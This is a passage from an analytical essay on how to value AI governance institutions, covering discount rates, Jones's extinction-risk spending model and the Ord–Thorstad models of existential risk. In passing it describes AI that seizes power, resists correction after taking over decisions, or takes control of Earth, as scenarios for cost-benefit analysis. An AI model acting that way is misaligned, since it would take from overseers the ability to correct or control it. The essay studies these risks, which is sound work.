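Even a perfect measurement of the mita's effect would be weak evidence of how long the effects of institutions usually last, because researchers seldom study effects that have faded. If 1,000 institutions each had an effect with a 2% chance of lapsing every year, only about 18 of those effects would remain after 200 years. A historian who studied just those 18 would conclude that the effects of institutions last for centuries, although more than 98% of the original effects had lapsed.

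How a case was chosen can therefore matter more than how long its effects lasted. Finding that a randomly chosen institution's effects have lasted 190 years favours a lapse rate of 1% over one of 3% by nearly 50 to one. The same finding favours neither rate if the institution was chosen because its effects were still visible. Real research falls between these cases, since economists don't know the answer before they look but are more likely to notice an institution whose effects have lasted.

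Some of the mita's effects have faded. Dell's main estimates suggest that it reduced average schooling in 1940 by about 0.2 years, when the regional average was less than half a year. She found little evidence of a gap by 2001, after schooling had become nearly universal. In the 1989 local elections, the mita raised the share of blank and spoiled ballots, which the Shining Path guerrillas had encouraged, by about 11 percentage points. By 2002 that difference had disappeared. A study that looked only at schooling and voting after 2000 might have concluded that the mita had no lasting effects.

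Another difficulty is the long gap between the first and last observations. Dell has data on land or schooling for several years in between, which is more than many such studies have, but nobody measured household consumption in 1700 or 1900. The 25% loss might have been roughly constant since the sixteenth century, or it might have grown mainly after the road-building of the 1950s, and a comparison of living standards in 2001 cannot show which is closer to the truth. To someone deciding in 1573 with a discount rate of 3%, a permanent yearly loss that began at once would count about 75,500 times as much as the same loss beginning in 1953. At a rate of 0.1%, it would count only about 1.5 times as much.

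An institution's effects can also change direction. *Reversal of Fortune* attributes the decline of once-rich colonies to institutions that Europeans introduced, though the high p-value in the re-test makes this a weak example. Land ownership in Peru is a better one. Under Spanish rule, communal ownership gave peasants in the mita districts some protection from landlords. After the new republic withdrew legal recognition of communal ownership, peasants there were more exposed to confiscation than their neighbours on long-established estates.

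Forced labour does not always leave a place poorer. Dell and Benjamin Olken, in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (2020), studied areas of Java where the Dutch used forced labour to grow sugar in the nineteenth century. Places close to the old sugar factories are now richer and more industrialised than similar places nearby, partly because the factories brought roads and railways. The system was still cruel to the people who lived under it, but its long-run economic effect would have been hard to predict from the kind of institution it was.

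Francisco Toledo, the viceroy who organised the mita, planned it carefully. He ordered an inventory of the mines and used a census to work out how many men he needed to restore silver production to its level in the 1550s. Spanish officials could foresee some of the immediate harm, and knew that earlier mining in the Caribbean had devastated the local population. But to foresee the mita's effects in 2001, Toledo would have had to predict Peru's independence, the abolition of communal land, the invention of motor vehicles and lobbying by landowners whose estates did not yet exist. He might even have expected a benefit, since conscripts sold local goods in Potosí, which became one of the largest cities in the world.

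The founders of an AI agency are in a similar position. They can reasonably estimate what its tests will prevent in the next decade, but they know very little about the governments and technologies that will determine its effects in two centuries. If nobody can predict an effect, it is no reason to fund an institution in advance, even if historians can see the effect clearly afterwards.

### Two centuries at 3%

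Even if the founders could be certain that an effect would stay constant for 200 years, most of its present value would, at the discount rates governments normally use, still come from the early decades.

| Discount rate | Share from the first 30 years | Share from the first 50 years | Share from the second century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 87% | 97% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 59% | 77% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 38% | 55% | 18% |
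| 0.1% | 16% | 27% | 48% |

These figures assume the benefit is the same sum every year. If the benefit is instead a fixed percentage of consumption, like the effect Dell estimated, and incomes rise by 1.5% a year, discounting it at 3% is nearly the same as discounting a constant sum at 1.5%. The second century then matters more, but the first 50 years still provide over half the value.

At a 3% discount rate, the hypothetical body that prevents £50m of harm a year has benefits worth £957m if they last 50 years and £1,237m if they last 200, both more than its £853m cost. A weaker body that cost the same but prevented only £20m of harm a year would have benefits worth £383m over 50 years or £495m over 200, both less than its cost.

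At a discount rate of 0.1%, however, the weaker body's benefits would be worth £965m if they lasted 50 years, slightly less than its costs of £995m, and £3,588m if they lasted 200 years, far more than its costs. Evidence about the distant future can therefore reverse the decision at a rate that low, but doubts about the size and direction of the effect also matter most there.

At a 3% discount rate, the original body's benefits must last about 40 years to cover its cost, so historical evidence could still matter if it showed that effects rarely lapse in their early years. But a study of an effect that has lasted two centuries cannot show how many similar effects ended in their first 40 years. To find that out, researchers would have to follow institutions and their effects from the start, as Lewis did for American agencies, and include the ones that failed.

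## Charles Jones's estimate of what to spend against extinction risk from AI

Governing AI can be worthwhile even without counting effects that last for centuries. If advanced AI might kill everyone within a few decades, most of the people in danger are already alive, and governments regularly pay to protect living people from far smaller risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) used this reasoning to estimate what the United States should spend on making AI safer. He concluded that spending more than 1% of GDP a year was usually justified, even if future generations were given no weight.

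### From Covid-19 to the value of a life

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of Americans and led people to give up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to avoid it. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar effort might be reasonable. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people.

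The more general argument uses the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10m, which is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

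Scaling up what people would pay to avoid small risks is questionable, because someone who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a thousand times larger. Jones's full model allows for this in part by treating each further dollar of lost consumption as more painful than the last.

### What the model recommends

In the model, a single danger arrives after a fixed number of years, and people can spend a share of GDP in each of those years to make it less likely. The chance of extinction is

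p₀[(1 − φ) + φe^(−kX)]

where p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, X is total spending measured in years of GDP, and k is how effective the spending is. Jones chose a baseline for each input and then ran ten million simulations with values drawn from a range.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
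| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m to $15m |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In Jones's baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he changed one input at a time, the best share ranged from 5.9%, if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if he counted both people alive today and a future population of the same size. In the simulations that ignored future generations, the best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of these simulations. It was zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

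These percentages are higher than the model's assumptions justify. Its equations include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. Jones repeated the equations in slides from August 2025, where he notes that, in the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10m a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP a year would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade, for a reduction worth about $33,000.

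Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. Optimal spending in the model is then zero at a risk of 1% and 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and it reaches 15.8% only at a risk of 10%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. So the model can still support a very large programme, but only if AI is considerably more dangerous, or safety work more effective, than Jones's baseline assumes.

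Many researchers think the risk is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But those questions were not about the next ten years, and they covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. A group of forecasters with strong records on other questions put the risk at 0.38%.

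### Why the discount rate matters little here

Jones discounts at about 1% a year, but his result depends less on this rate than on the estimate of extinction risk. Saving a life valued at $10m ten years from now is worth about $9.1m today at a 1% rate, $7.4m at 3% and $5.1m at 7%. Raising the rate from 1% to 7% therefore cuts the benefit by 44%, whereas replacing the researchers' 5% estimate of the risk with the forecasters' 0.38% cuts it by 92%. The effectiveness of spending is at least as uncertain as the risk.

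The discount rate matters so little because the estimate leaves out future generations. It counts only the remaining lifetimes of people alive today, and the $10m assigned to each life already reflects how much they value their later years. If the danger were a century away, a 7% rate would reduce the value of each life saved to about $12,000.

### What a governance body would have to achieve

The value-of-life argument does not depend on the model's faulty accounting. If each of about 340 million American lives is valued at $10m, the total is $3,400 trillion, so lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340bn before discounting. In his slides, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100bn a year. Ten years of that spending would be worth its cost if it cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points.

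With the baseline effectiveness, though, it would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by only about 0.012 points, a benefit of some $400bn. The baseline may understate how effective the first projects would be. In the formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth, but a field that has had little money probably still has some cheap and valuable work to do. Jones chose the effectiveness figures as plausible assumptions, without measurements to support them. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said he could not give the exact right amount to spend (Gilson 2026).

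The paper values a reduction in risk however it is achieved, but does not show how much a testing centre, a regulator or a treaty would reduce it. The American centre costs about $10m a year, excluding its loan. Over ten years, it would justify that cost by lowering the chance of extinction by only 1 in 34 million, a change too small for anyone to detect.

One way to estimate the centre's effect is to multiply several guesses. Say there is a 1% chance that AI would otherwise kill everyone, a 5% chance that the centre's tests would reveal the danger, a 20% chance that somebody would then act in time, and a 10% chance that nobody else would have found the problem. The centre then lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $34bn. If each of the last three guesses is ten times too high, the benefit is $34m, well below the $100m cost.

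The effect could also be negative. A commenter on a forum post called *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* asked how much risk reduction a dollar would buy, and worried about what $100bn a year would do. The commenter pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of having made it worse. A test that gave false reassurance could also increase the risk, and multiplying by $3,400 trillion makes a possible harm look as enormous as a possible benefit.

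Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that governments should spend much more on reducing the risks from AI, as well as those from nuclear war and pandemics. Like Jones, they rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that democratic governments should not be guided by one prominent argument from the interests of future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Governments could still count what present citizens would willingly pay for the sake of later people.

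Counting only present lives is a sensible way to win support from voters who care mainly about people alive today. But we can give later generations great weight without demanding unlimited sacrifice from the present one, just as we can reject pure time preference without accepting Ramsey's very high savings rates. Counting only present lives also makes a disaster that kills 99% of people almost as bad as one that kills everyone, so it gives little reason to prioritize preventing extinction over other ways to save lives.

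### What rapid growth does to the discount rate

Advanced AI might also make the economy grow much faster, which would sharply raise the discount rate for money. With pure time preference at 0.5%, μ at 1.25 and growth at 20% a year, the Ramsey rule gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 20% = 25.5%. After ten years of such growth, people would be about six times richer and would gain far less from an extra pound.

| Years until the benefit | £1bn discounted at 3% | £1bn discounted at 25.5% | Weight of a life saved, discounted at 0.5% |
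|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £744m | £103m | 95% |
| 30 | £412m | £1.1m | 86% |

At this rate, the hypothetical body that costs £100m a year for ten years and then prevents £50m of harm a year would have benefits worth only £20m, against costs of £352m. Its costs would exceed its benefits even if its rules were permanent. The result would be much better if the harm it prevented grew in line with the economy, because that growth would offset part of the wealth effect. The effective discount rate would then be δ + (μ − 1)g, or 5.5%.

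A life saved in the future keeps most of its weight because its money value rises as people get richer. This cancels the wealth effect and leaves only δ as the discount rate. An official who instead discounted a fixed £2m per life at 25.5% would value a life saved in thirty years at about £2,200.

The same growth is an argument for waiting, since a government six times richer could pay for safety work with much less hardship. This argument holds only if the danger also comes later. If the systems that speed up growth are also the ones that might kill people, the government has to pay for safety work before it becomes rich.

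In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to test what investors expect. They argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction, because people who expect to be much richer want to spend more now, and people who expect to die have little reason to save. They also found that countries' real rates had tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Long-term rates were low when they first published the argument in early 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within about thirty years.

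Interest rates are an imperfect test of what investors expect from AI. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down, and investors who foresee extinction cannot profit from being right. A rise in rates would not by itself show whether investors expected wealth or disaster. It could also mislead officials who took their discount rate from the market, because fear of extinction would raise the rate and make an institution that could prevent extinction look less valuable.

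### When pure time preference cancels out

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. Each year of use permanently raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones estimated that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. Another year of use therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and a gain of 10%, both in every later year, so it is worth continuing. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and people should stop at once.

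How much someone cares about the distant future makes no difference to either answer, because pure time preference scales the cost and the gain equally. Adding up all the later years multiplies both by 100 at a rate of 1% a year, and by 20 at 5%.

The result depends instead on μ. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption, and eventually the gamble stops being worthwhile. With a yearly risk of 1% and μ at 1, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With μ at 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

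The cancellation requires the growth and the risk to come at the same moment and their effects to last equally long. In Jones's second model the effects do not last equally long, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring many of the same gains without AI. A patient society therefore has less to gain from taking the risk. Jones considered the extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite overnight. Even that has limited value when μ is 2, because wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. When he lowered the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction fell from 7.1% to 3.1%.

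Longer lives reverse this result. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the same cut in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is partly because the population grows faster forever if the death rate falls and the birth rate doesn't. But Jones shows that the acceptable risk can be high even with a fixed number of births. If everyone lived twice as long and future wellbeing counted as much as present wellbeing, a planner who maximised total wellbeing would accept a 50% chance of extinction. People who care more about humanity's survival than about the total number of years lived would reject that bargain.

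The gains from growth may also not be permanent. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the long-run value of faster progress depends on whether it brings humanity's end closer. If everything happens sooner, including the end, the gain may disappear.

The cancellation does not usually apply to a governance body either, because its costs are temporary and the survival it protects may be permanent. Suppose a policy costs 10% of consumption for one year and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Using Jones's values, the benefit is 0.6% of consumption in every later year. That benefit is worth 60% of a year's consumption at a discount rate of 1% and 12% at 5%, but only 8.6% at 7%, which is less than the cost. The discount rate can decide whether such a policy is worthwhile because the benefit includes the lives of people not yet born.

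### How much risk would be worth taking

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider dangers that appear only after AI has taken over most important decisions. An AI might pursue harmful goals from the start, or it might begin with good goals and resist correction when circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with much faster growth under AI, and ask how much risk a government that wanted to maximise wellbeing would accept.

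With growth of 30%, μ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. Certain extinction would be acceptable only if it were at least 196 years away. For a possible disaster 50 years after the takeover, the limit is 1.2%, and it depends much more on the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable risk of extinction after 50 years |
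|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 0.28% | 1.24% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 3.34% |

Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this only when μ is 1 or less. When μ is 1, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. At their preferred μ of 1.5, the same cut lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%. As in Jones's second model, this is because wellbeing has a ceiling that ordinary growth eventually gets close to, and patient people are willing to wait.

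The very low limit of 0.28% also depends on an assumption about how good life already is. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With μ at 1.5, they already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could bring, and a year of life is worth over 400 times their yearly consumption. Jones puts it at six times yearly consumption, based on what people pay for safety. Using six instead, with growth, μ and the discount rate unchanged, raises the acceptable risk to about 16%.

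Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for complete safety if nobody could stop AI. Even with μ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because the calculation assumes that consumption grows by 30% a year, they would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years, so the sacrifice is close to a seven-year delay in becoming rich. If growth turned out to be slower, giving up the same percentage would keep them poor for much longer.

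## What a cut in this century's extinction risk is worth to later centuries

Charles Jones's estimate mostly counts people alive today. If later generations matter just as much, with no pure time preference, the loss from extinction would also include every later century humanity might have had, and a body that made extinction slightly less likely could seem worth almost any sum. The philosopher Toby Ord tested that idea with a simple model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) and found that the benefit was "large, but not overwhelming" unless further assumptions held. David Thorstad, another philosopher, developed the model into a critique of the idea in *High risk, low reward*.

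Suppose that an AI governance body removes a tenth of this century's extinction risk and then closes, without changing the risk in later centuries. If this century's risk was 20%, the body lowers it to 18%. Thorstad uses 20% to represent a pessimistic view. Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100 is close to that, though it includes disasters that people survive but never recover from. Removing a tenth of the risk would be an extraordinary achievement, but the value is proportional to the reduction, so a body that removed a thousandth would be worth a hundredth as much.

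### Why the level of risk cancels out

In the model, every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same extinction risk, r. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The body raises the chance of survival by r/10, so its value is

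(r/10) × (v/r) = v/10

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same whatever the level of risk. At 20%, the body adds two percentage points to the chance of gaining 5v, which is worth 0.1v. At 2%, it adds a fifth of a point to the chance of gaining 50v, which is also worth 0.1v. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) quotes Ord's explanation that a high risk leaves little future to save and a low one leaves little risk to remove, with "no sweet spot between these extremes".

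The answer changes if the body removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk. One point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, so each point is worth less when the risk is higher. For an AI body, it seems more natural to assume that it removes a fraction of the risk. A test that catches one in ten dangerous models removes about a tenth of the risk from such models, whether they are common or rare.

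But that tenth refers to extinction risk from all causes. If AI accounts for half of that risk, the body has to remove a fifth of the risk from AI. If AI accounts for a twentieth, even eliminating the risk from AI would not be enough. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a leading argument that AI's share is large, namely that AI systems would seize power because it would help them achieve almost any goal. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. The argument has to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he thinks neither the informal nor the mathematical versions do so.

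The value v/10 equals ten years of the whole world's wellbeing, far more than any plausible budget for the body. At today's population, removing a millionth of this century's risk would be worth about 800,000 years of life, so an institute that did this for $10m a year would still be a bargain. Thorstad's example is an action that removes a trillionth of the risk, which by the same arithmetic is worth about ten months of one person's life. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

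### If the body lasts for ever

Now suppose the body never closes and cuts every century's extinction risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The future is then worth 0.82v/0.18, or about 4.56v, which is about 0.56v more than the 4v it is worth without the body.

This is surprisingly little for a permanent institution. Even with its help, humanity can expect to survive only about four and a half more centuries, so people will probably not be alive for most of the centuries it is meant to protect. Thorstad finds that even abolishing extinction risk for several centuries adds only v for each of them. Making the institution stronger would add more value than making it last longer, since a permanent 90% cut in the risk would be worth 45v.

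Real institutions also lapse. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to effects that last for different lengths of time. In a simple version, the body is certain to last this century but has only a 37% chance of surviving each later century, as a 1% yearly lapse rate implies. The gain then falls from 0.56v to 0.14v, barely more than if the body had closed after a century.

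Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because they might have more people or better lives. The table gives the value of cutting only this century's risk by a tenth if each century's value grows with the number of centuries that have passed, or with its square or cube.

| Growth in the value of later centuries | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
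| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v |

Cubic growth would make the body very valuable even at a constant risk of 20%. It could happen if people settled space in every direction at once, because the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. But the table assumes that this growth starts almost immediately, while forecasts suggest that the human population will eventually shrink. Thorstad therefore treats cubic growth as an extreme case.

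### If the danger is temporary

The result changes most if humanity is living through an unusually dangerous time, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, of which 999v comes from later centuries. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is worth 20v, or 200 times as much as when the risk never falls.

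A cut in this century's extinction risk is worth a great deal to later centuries only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Centuries of 20% risk, including this one | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0v | 20v | 200v |
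| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should make a great effort to survive it, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever happens on the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

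Nobody knows which of these futures is right, but even a small chance that the danger is temporary greatly raises the value of the cut. If there is a 2.3% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%, the one-century cut is worth about 0.56v, as much as a body that lasts for ever when the danger never ends. At a 0.5% chance, the possibility of a safer future still accounts for half of the cut's value. To keep the value near v/10, Thorstad would need to be very confident that the danger is permanent.

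Averaging this way can let a very unlikely scenario dominate the result. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the later risk is one in a billion per century would add 2,000v, and the whole decision would then depend on a guess that nobody could check. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A government can reasonably consider that the danger may be temporary without basing its budget on the most extreme version of that possibility.

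### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) argues that the risk is high because humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. If wisdom catches up, humanity could reach what Ord calls existential security, in which the risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security?*).

The online encyclopedia entry *Duration of the time of perils*, by Pablo, reproduces Carl Shulman's more practical reasons for expecting this to happen within a few centuries. For example, cheap sensors and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, local production could help societies recover from disruption, and settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth. Shulman also expects well-behaved AI to block threats from dangerous AI.

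Another argument is that humanity may eventually run out of dangerous things to invent. If most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, surviving for another thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had dealt with them. But it could be hard to get that far. In Sittler's example, humanity has to invent 500 more technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying it, and the chance of surviving them all is about 0.7%.

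Thorstad finds the argument from wisdom too vague. Ord hopes that humanity will become more united and patient, but the risk has to fall about 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%. Thorstad reasons that if a government represents only 5% of the world's people, uniting the world would give it at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so make extinction at most twenty times more important to it. The increase would be smaller for China and India, which each already contain more than 15% of the world's people. Even if the risk also fell twentyfold, to 1%, the one-century cut would be worth 2v instead of 20v.

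Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As in Jones's model, survival becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so a sensible society moves workers and scientists into safety work. In the model, extinction risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, while the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. Finally, each country would prefer to let others pay for safety.

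Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 for the next century. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

Thorstad explicitly leaves out the argument that AI could end the danger. This is a serious omission for anyone applying his conclusion to an AI governance institution, because AI is central to several of Shulman's reasons for thinking the danger could be temporary. Still, AI would have to end the danger after being one of its main causes, and nobody has shown that it will. The evidence is strong enough to take the possibility of a temporary danger seriously, but not to assume it.

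### Could governance end the danger?

Ord gives institutions a central role in reducing the risk. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, he warned at a seminar that "either we destroy ourselves or we build institutions to manage it", and suggested that the world start by committing 1% of its GDP. In an unpublished paper that Sittler quotes, Ord mentions that experience with arms control could transfer to new risks, and argues that stable institutions could deal with risks as they arise. Countries' reluctance to pay for safety strengthens the case for an international body, which could make each country's contribution conditional on the others'.

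A body that caused the fall in risk would be worth far more than one that only helped humanity survive until then. The future is worth 4v without the fall, and 800v if the risk falls to 0.1% after this century. A body that raised the chance of that fall by one percentage point would therefore add about 8v, even if it did nothing about the risk this century. It would deserve no credit for the fall if that was going to happen anyway.

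However, safety that depends on an institution lasts only as long as the institution. Suppose that an international agency takes over next century and holds the risk at 0.1% per century, but has a 1% chance of lapsing each year. If it lapses, the risk returns to 20% for good. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth then falls from 20v to about 0.13v. Even with a 0.1% yearly chance of lapsing, the value is only about 0.31v. Keeping half of the original 20v would require the chance of a lapse to be no more than about 0.1% per century.

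No known institution comes close to that record. Governance could more plausibly end the danger by producing something that would last without the original institution, such as vaccines that work against any virus or a reliable method for building safe AI. A series of institutions could also work if each took over before the previous one failed. Thorstad accepts that institutions founded now might reduce the risk for several centuries, but doubts that they or their descendants will still do so in millions of years. Shulman answers that advanced AI could enforce a treaty for billions of years, which would require a far lower lapse rate than any human organisation has achieved.

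### Extinction in the discount rate

Even with no pure time preference, the century model discounts each future century for the chance of extinction, using the weight (1 − r)^i. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on an effective altruism forum, explains that Ord would discount only for the chance of catastrophe, and that this chance varies over time.

The best-known official discount for extinction risk is the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, which implies about a 9.5% chance of extinction per century. The Review conceded that this seemed high, since humanity would have been remarkably lucky to survive so long at that rate. The Treasury's old 1% term would have implied 63% a century if it had covered only extinction, but it also covered other hazards. Discounting for extinction has academic support too. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity With Extinction Discounting*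 (2020), Graciela Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Stern derived such a discount from the principle that everyone who comes to exist should count equally.

A constant rate also assumes that the danger never passes. If the danger is temporary, the discount for extinction should fall to almost nothing after this century, from about 0.22% a year (a risk of 20% a century) to about 0.001% a year (0.1% a century). If Stern's 0.1% a year applied to all later centuries instead, the one-century cut would be worth about 0.21v, not 20v. The difference would hardly matter for a railway or a sea wall that is useful for a few decades. But officials who adopt a constant 0.1% for a body that prevents extinction take a side, perhaps unintentionally, in the dispute between Ord and Thorstad.

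### The "Paradox of Doom"

If extinction risk raises the discount rate, people who recognise a greater danger should care less about the future, including future efforts to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that this helps explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes.

In the model, everyone faces a constant yearly chance of dying, m, and humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction, M. These risks are the only reasons for discounting. Selfish people multiply the value of consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M) for each year of delay, and they do not care whether they die alone or with everyone else.

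People who care about their descendants as much as themselves treat the two risks differently. If a family has a birth rate of b, the yearly factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, so only the extinction term, 1 − M, remains. Children can enjoy what their parents did not live to consume, but births cannot protect a family from human extinction. The same holds in the long run for a government that maximises total wellbeing.

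Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene". Births protect it only partly, because a child carries half of each parent's genes. The table uses their formulas with a 1% yearly chance of individual death, a constant population, and a gene-dilution parameter of 0.5.

| Perspective | Discount rate if extinction risk is 0.2% a year | Discount rate if it is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 1.2% | 2.0% |
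| Selfish gene | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Family or society that values all generations equally | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The higher extinction risk adds about 0.8 percentage points to every discount rate. The rate for the most altruistic perspective rises fivefold, the largest proportional increase. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it, and that neglecting prevention then increases the danger further.

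Growiec and Prettner are right that a higher chance of extinction is a good reason to put less money into a railway or a pension fund, because its future users may not exist. But their conclusion about prevention does not follow from their model, because M is fixed in all the equations and nobody can spend anything to lower it. They allow an exception if people believe that a policy would succeed in lowering the risk, and this exception is the case that matters for a body whose purpose is to lower it.

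### Fixed and reducible risk

Separating the risk that a body can reduce from the risk it cannot largely resolves the paradox. Suppose that each century's 20% risk consists of ten percentage points from AI, which an AI body could reduce, and ten from other sources, such as engineered diseases, which it could not. Removing a fifth of this century's AI risk lowers the total by two points and is worth 0.1v, as before. The table shows how the results change if either part is twice as large in every century. The last column gives the value of a body that eliminates AI risk permanently.

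| Fixed risk | AI risk | Removing a fifth of the AI risk this century | Eliminating the AI risk for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.10v | 5.0v |
| 20% | 10% | 0.07v | 1.7v |
| 10% | 20% | 0.13v | 6.7v |

When the fixed risk doubles, the body becomes less valuable, as Growiec and Prettner would predict, because the people it saves have a shorter future. But the body becomes more valuable if the AI risk doubles, because it can reduce that risk. If the AI risk doubled only in this century, the value of removing a fifth of it would double too, to 0.2v.

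Officials would undervalue a body that reduces extinction risk if they kept discounting later centuries at the old level of risk. In the first row, the perfect body adds ten points to the chance of surviving each century. At the old level of risk, surviving a century is worth 5v, so each century's protection is worth 0.5v. Later protection matters only if humanity is still there to receive it, so its value is discounted by the risk of extinction. Discounting at the old rate of 20% a century would give a total of 2.5v. But once the body is at work, the risk is only 10% a century, so the correct total is 5v, twice as much.

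The opposite mistake is to count the extra chance of survival twice, once as a direct benefit and again through a lower discount rate. The safest method is to calculate the value of the future with and without the institution, using the risks that apply in each case, and take the difference as the institution's value.

Delay turns some of the reducible risk into fixed risk. If the one-century cut starts next century, humanity must first survive this century without it, so the value falls from 0.1v to 0.08v. If this century's risk were 50%, the value would be 0.05v. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion holds in this case, but it is a reason to start sooner.

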